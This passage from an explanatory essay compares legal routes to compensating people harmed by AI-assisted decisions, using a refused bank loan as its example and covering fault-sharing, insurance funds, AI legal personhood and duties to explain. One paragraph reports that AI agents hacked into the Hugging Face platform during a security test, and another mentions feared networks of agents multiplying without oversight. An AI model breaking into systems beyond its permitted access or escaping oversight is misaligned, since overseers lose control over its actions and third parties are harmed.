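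That proposal still depended on who decided. According to its preamble, it did not need to cover cases where an AI system only advised the person who decided, because a victim could trace the harm to that person. The applicant would have had help if the model alone had refused him, but probably not if the officer had refused him after seeing the score. If the decision was joint, his lawyers would have had to argue about which of those two cases it resembled. National rules on fault and proof now apply to all these cases.

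### Insurance, public funds and AI as a legal person

Legislators can also require an insurer to pay first and argue about fault later. The UK's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 does this for self-driving cars. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer compensates the victim and can then recover the money from anyone who was at fault, such as the manufacturer. The victim doesn't have to find out whether the cause was a sensor, a software update or a missed repair.

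A public or industry fund can pay even when there is no insurer to sue. After the 2006 Act, some mesothelioma victims still could not trace a former employer or its insurer. Under the Mesothelioma Act 2014, a fund financed by a levy on the insurance industry pays them. A similar fund for AI could compensate people harmed by a system whose provider had disappeared.

Both schemes compensate victims faster than a lawsuit would, but they can weaken the incentive to be careful. A bank that pays a flat premium loses nothing by wrongly refusing another applicant. An insurer could charge more to banks with higher error rates, but it would have trouble measuring how often they wrongly refuse loans. Insurers also prefer risks that don't all lead to claims at once. If fifty banks use the same model, one faulty update could produce claims against all of them in the same week.

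Lending poses a further difficulty because a refused loan is harmful only if the applicant should have got it. An insurer can usually confirm that a car crash happened, but after a refused loan, an insurer or a fund would still have to establish whether the applicant qualified. It would not need to find out whether the officer or the model was at fault, but it could not pay everyone who was turned down.

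A more radical proposal would make the AI system itself a legal person that owns assets or carries insurance. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons". More than 150 experts objected in an open letter, and in 2020 the Parliament called for rules that give AI systems no legal personality.

Supporters of making the model a legal person can point out that victims would have one defendant to sue, as they do with a company, and would not have to trace the roles of the officer, the bank and the vendor. But somebody would have to give the model enough money to pay damages. If the bank gave it only £10,000, an applicant who won £100,000 would go without the other £90,000, while the bank kept the profits from its lending. A legislator could prevent this by requiring the model to carry £1 million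 of insurance, but could just as well require the bank to carry it.

The idea is more persuasive when an AI system has no owner. Farrar describes a proposal by three Harvard researchers to classify AI systems as medieval English law classified animals, by how dangerous they are and whether someone is responsible for them. Owned systems are like dogs, whose owners pay for the harm they cause. A low-risk model that thousands of developers have copied and modified is like a fox, which people mostly tolerated. A dangerous system with no identifiable owner is like a wolf, which people hunted. The researchers worry about future networks of agents that earn money and create more agents without oversight.

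If such an agent held money, legal personality might let a victim claim that money. But the victim would still need a court that could seize it before the agent moved it. Farrar reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents surprised their creators by hacking into the Hugging Face platform during a security test. Those agents had an identifiable developer, so nobody had to treat them as legal persons to find a defendant.

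### The methods compared

The table applies the five methods to a joint decision in the loan case, in which the officer rated the applicant a good risk but the combined score fell below the cut-off. It assumes that the law allows a claim for the applicant's financial loss unless the method excludes it.

| Method | Who pays | What he must prove | Who has reason to take care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing fault | The bank and the vendor, if both were careless | Their carelessness, and that it contributed to the refusal | Both; the bank has more reason to check the vendor if it may owe the whole |
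| The asbestos rule | Anyone whose carelessness materially increased the risk | Carelessness and increased risk, where nobody can prove the actual cause | Everyone who adds to the risk, but a guilty party may gain by not keeping logs |
| Liability of the organisation | The bank, and the vendor if it counts as an agent | A wrong by the bank or its staff, or unlawful discrimination | Mainly the bank |
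| EU product liability | Nobody, because he lost only money | For an injury, a defect and a causal link, with help from presumptions | The vendor, for products that can injure people or damage property |
| Insurance or a fund | An insurer, or whoever finances the fund | That the bank wrongly refused him and what he lost | Whoever pays the premiums or levy, if these rise with errors |

None of these methods requires the applicant to show whether the officer or the model really decided. But most of them still require him to prove that a person or organisation did something wrong, which can be just as hard if the bank and the vendor hold all the records.

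For lending, the best rule is probably to make the bank liable to the applicant for the whole loss and to presume a mistake if the bank cannot produce adequate records. The bank chose the formula and the vendor, and it can change both. It also has much more leverage over the vendor than the applicant does, so it can demand logs and a share of the compensation. The drawback is that a careful bank will sometimes pay for a refusal that was correct but badly documented, and borrowers will bear some of that cost through higher interest rates. The rule would be hardest on small lenders, which have less power to negotiate with vendors.

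### If the organisation pays, who explains?

Someone could object that these rules let the bank pay the victim instead of explaining the decision. Because the bank is liable whatever happened, nobody has to find out why the combined score was too low or defend the cut-off. The bank can treat compensation as a cost of doing business and keep using the same formula.

Tesla's other cases lend this some support. In September 2026 the company settled a lawsuit over a 2023 crash in which a Model S on Autopilot hit a parked fire engine, killing the driver and seriously injuring his brother. The terms are confidential and the case did not reach a jury, according to *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The family may have received a fair sum, but there was no public finding on how far the driver or the system had caused the crash.

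Identifying a single decider would not have prevented that, because individuals and companies can also settle claims about their own decisions. The objection does show that compensation is only one part of accountability. A legislator who makes the bank pay should separately require it to explain the refusal and reconsider the application. The GDPR already does something like this for automated decisions, and Ye's ownership checkpoints would give the bank a person who could answer. Neither requires that person to pay the compensation.

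Fault-based rules can discourage explanations. If the bank owes money only when someone was careless, its lawyers have good reason to tell the staff to say nothing. If it owes the money regardless of fault, it has less to lose by explaining, but also less need to investigate to defend itself. The duty to explain therefore needs its own penalty, such as a fine from the regulator or the presumption against a bank without records.

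If the officer risked having to pay £30,000 herself, her safest course would be to insist that she had followed the workflow. If the organisation had to pay instead, she could more easily tell the applicant that she had rated him a good borrower and the formula had overridden her rating.
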